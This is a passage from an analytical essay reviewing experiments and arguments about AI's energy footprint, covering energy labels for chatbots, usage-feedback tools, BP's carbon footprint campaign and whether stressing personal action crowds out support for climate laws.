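Experiments on AI's footprint that measure behaviour have tested information about energy use, not claims about who is responsible. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. A randomly chosen group also saw energy grades modelled on the European Union's label, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. Without the grades, 9 of 192 people (under 5%) chose the three-star model. With them, 68 of 173 (39%) did.

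This effect is far larger than the 2% that letters about neighbours' electricity use achieved in American homes. However, the participants had little at stake, since they were earning a pound for about ten minutes of someone else's task. A person writing a job application may care more about a lower star rating. Although both models were secretly the same, people who had picked the efficient one were less satisfied with it. Klesel and Messer attribute this to low expectations, which is plausible, but people chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

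Showing people AI's resource use over a week has had mixed results. In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave nine students a browser extension that showed the energy and water their ChatGPT questions had used. The students reported guilt and greater awareness, but their total number of questions rose by 19%, even though the extension assumed 2.9 Wh per question, about nine times Altman's figure. With only nine students over one week, the rise doesn't show that the display failed, since one student's use rose sixteenfold because of writing they had to do.

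In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) gave eleven people a chatbot with a low-energy mode for five days. The participants used this mode for 56% of their 278 prompts, which the researchers estimate cut energy use by 47% compared with sending every prompt to the largest model. The study had no control group, and the participants came from the researchers' own networks and received daily reminders. The total saving was 145 Wh, slightly less than Bahi's reference value for one task given to a coding agent.

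### The argument that personal guilt protects companies

Some critics think that any attention to users' conduct does harm. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that people have started to treat individual AI use as a moral failing, and that this shields companies and governments. Their argument about the environment has roughly four steps:

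1. Public debate has room for only so much attention.
2. Figures for single prompts, carbon labels and advice about politeness spend that attention on users.
3. Less is then left for laws, disclosure and the design of the products.
4. Companies therefore face less pressure to change.

They do not deny that users have some responsibility, but add that the products discourage restraint, for example when a chatbot ends its answer by suggesting another question. This seems right, and it is a good reason to ask companies to change this design.

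The second step treats labels as if they concerned only users, but compulsory labels legally require companies to measure and publish, and the European fridge label also gives manufacturers a reason to build better fridges. The politeness example is also weaker than they suggest. They say that Altman called politeness a waste of money and computing, but he told a user that it had cost "tens of millions of dollars well spent".

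Maitra and colleagues support the claim about attention with studies of the climate debate and an example from the philosopher Matej Cíbik. Cíbik argues that campaigners against slavery did better when they spoke of abolishing slavery than when they spoke of freeing slaves, because the first pointed towards legislation. The history also contains evidence for the other side. In the early 1790s hundreds of thousands of people in Britain gave up slave-grown sugar, and in 1792 campaigners sent Parliament over 500 petitions against the slave trade. The boycott and the petitioning grew together, and the boycott quite possibly recruited people for the petitions.

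#### BP and the carbon footprint

The best-known precedent for the argument is a campaign by the oil company BP. In 2004 it put a calculator online so that people could work out their own carbon footprint, and its advertisements, made by Ogilvy & Mather, asked the public what theirs was. William Rees and Mathis Wackernagel had developed the "ecological footprint" in the 1990s for quite different purposes, but BP helped popularise the personal version while it went on selling oil and gas.

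BP clearly had a motive for drawing attention to its customers' footprints. It is much harder to establish whether the campaign weakened support for climate laws, because nobody knows what people would have thought without it. Britain passed its Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, four years after the calculator appeared. The law might have come sooner or been stricter without the campaign, but the precedent does not show that attention to personal footprints blocks legislation.

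AI companies have also behaved differently from BP, which encouraged people to think that their own footprint was worth measuring and reducing. Altman and Google published figures that make a prompt's footprint look negligible, after journalists had been repeating a much higher figure. If the companies' figures divert attention, they do it by reassuring people. Maitra and colleagues' objection to making users feel guilty therefore applies more to newspaper advice than to what these companies have said.

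### Whether personal action weakens support for laws

Researchers have tested whether attention to personal conduct weakens support for laws or corporate duties, as Maitra and colleagues fear. They call this effect crowding out, and they tested it with climate policy, not AI.

Seth Werfel's *Household Behaviour Crowds Out Support for Climate Change Policy When Sufficient Progress Is Perceived* (2017) reports survey experiments with some 14,000 people in Japan. He asked a random selection of them to list the ways they had saved energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. These people were then less willing to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had done more. Werfel's explanation is that remembering their own efforts made them think enough was already happening.

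In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found across six experiments that people supported a carbon tax less if they could also support a painless measure, signing households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The experiments show that an easy remedy can make a costly one seem unnecessary. They don't show that personal virtue replaces law, because the painless measure was also a government policy. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the easy measure would achieve, though people still liked the measure.

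Asking people to change their habits can also weaken their support for climate action. In *"Don't Tell Me What to Do"* (2020), Risa Palm, Toby Bolsen and Justin Kingsland tested climate messages on about 1,900 Americans. Messages that recommended changes in personal behaviour made people less willing to act and less willing to vote for candidates who favoured climate measures. This is probably the best experimental support for Maitra and colleagues, because the messages themselves were about individual behaviour.

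Other researchers have found no harm, or the opposite effect. Margaret Willis and Juliet Schor's *Does Changing a Light Bulb Lead to Changing the World?* (2012) found that people who shop according to their principles are also more politically active. A survey can't show that the shopping caused the activism, since the same convictions may lead to both. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber ran experiments for *Moderating Spillover* (2021) and concluded that getting people to focus on their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces their support for climate policy and can increase it.

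These results are compatible. Crowding out seems to occur when people believe they have already solved much of the problem or resent being told what to do. A person who sees a small action as part of a larger effort may well support the law more. Maitra and colleagues are therefore wrong to say studies have established that personal and political accounts of responsibility often exclude each other, although this is a real risk in some circumstances.

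Brodeur and colleagues' results for AI are consistent with this. Their alarming text made people want both to use chatbots less and to regulate companies more. But the text did not praise anyone for cutting down or tell anyone to do so. Advice such as "use AI less" could have a different effect, especially if it leaves readers thinking that shorter prompts will take care of AI's footprint. Hagmann and his colleagues' result suggests a simple safeguard. An article that recommends switching off unwanted summaries can also point out that this will save only a tiny fraction of what data centres use.

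### Whether blaming companies makes users passive

The reverse worry is that people who hold only companies responsible will do nothing themselves. In Pierre Peyretou's inaction triangle, which Rottenberg and colleagues apply to AI, citizens shift responsibility to companies. The triangle is a model of how people excuse themselves from acting, and it doesn't measure how often they do so.

Four of the nine students who used the GPTFootprint extension made excuses of this kind. Three said that their own use contributed little, and the other wanted companies to take responsibility instead of users. Three of the four still used ChatGPT less that week, and the fourth was the student with the sixteenfold increase. The sample is far too small to support a general conclusion, but it shows that a person can blame the company and still cut down.

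Puntiroli and colleagues found a link between feeling less responsible and choosing versions that use more energy. The link was weak in the experiment with the image-recognition program, where each extra point on the responsibility rating was associated with choosing a version that ran about half a second faster. The experiment also provides no evidence about people who hold a company responsible, since participants could shift responsibility only to the program.

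In an experiment reported in *Collective Responsibility Amplifies Mitigation Behaviors* (2016), Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther asked some people to write about their personal responsibility for climate change and others about everyone's collective responsibility. Those who wrote about collective responsibility gave more money to a climate cause, so shifting the focus away from the individual need not make people passive. But the result might not hold for articles that blame only Google or Meta, because collective responsibility includes the person writing about it, while blaming technology companies usually leaves the reader out.

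The effect of passivity also depends on what people become passive about. Someone who blames Meta may ignore their own prompts and still object to a building permit, and Li and colleagues found people who wanted the public to hold companies to account. If a student stops worrying about recipe questions, the lost climate protection is worth less than 40 cents a year. The loss is hundreds of times larger if a programmer who runs agents all day decides that energy use is entirely the provider's business, and the provider can't see which of those tasks were worth running.
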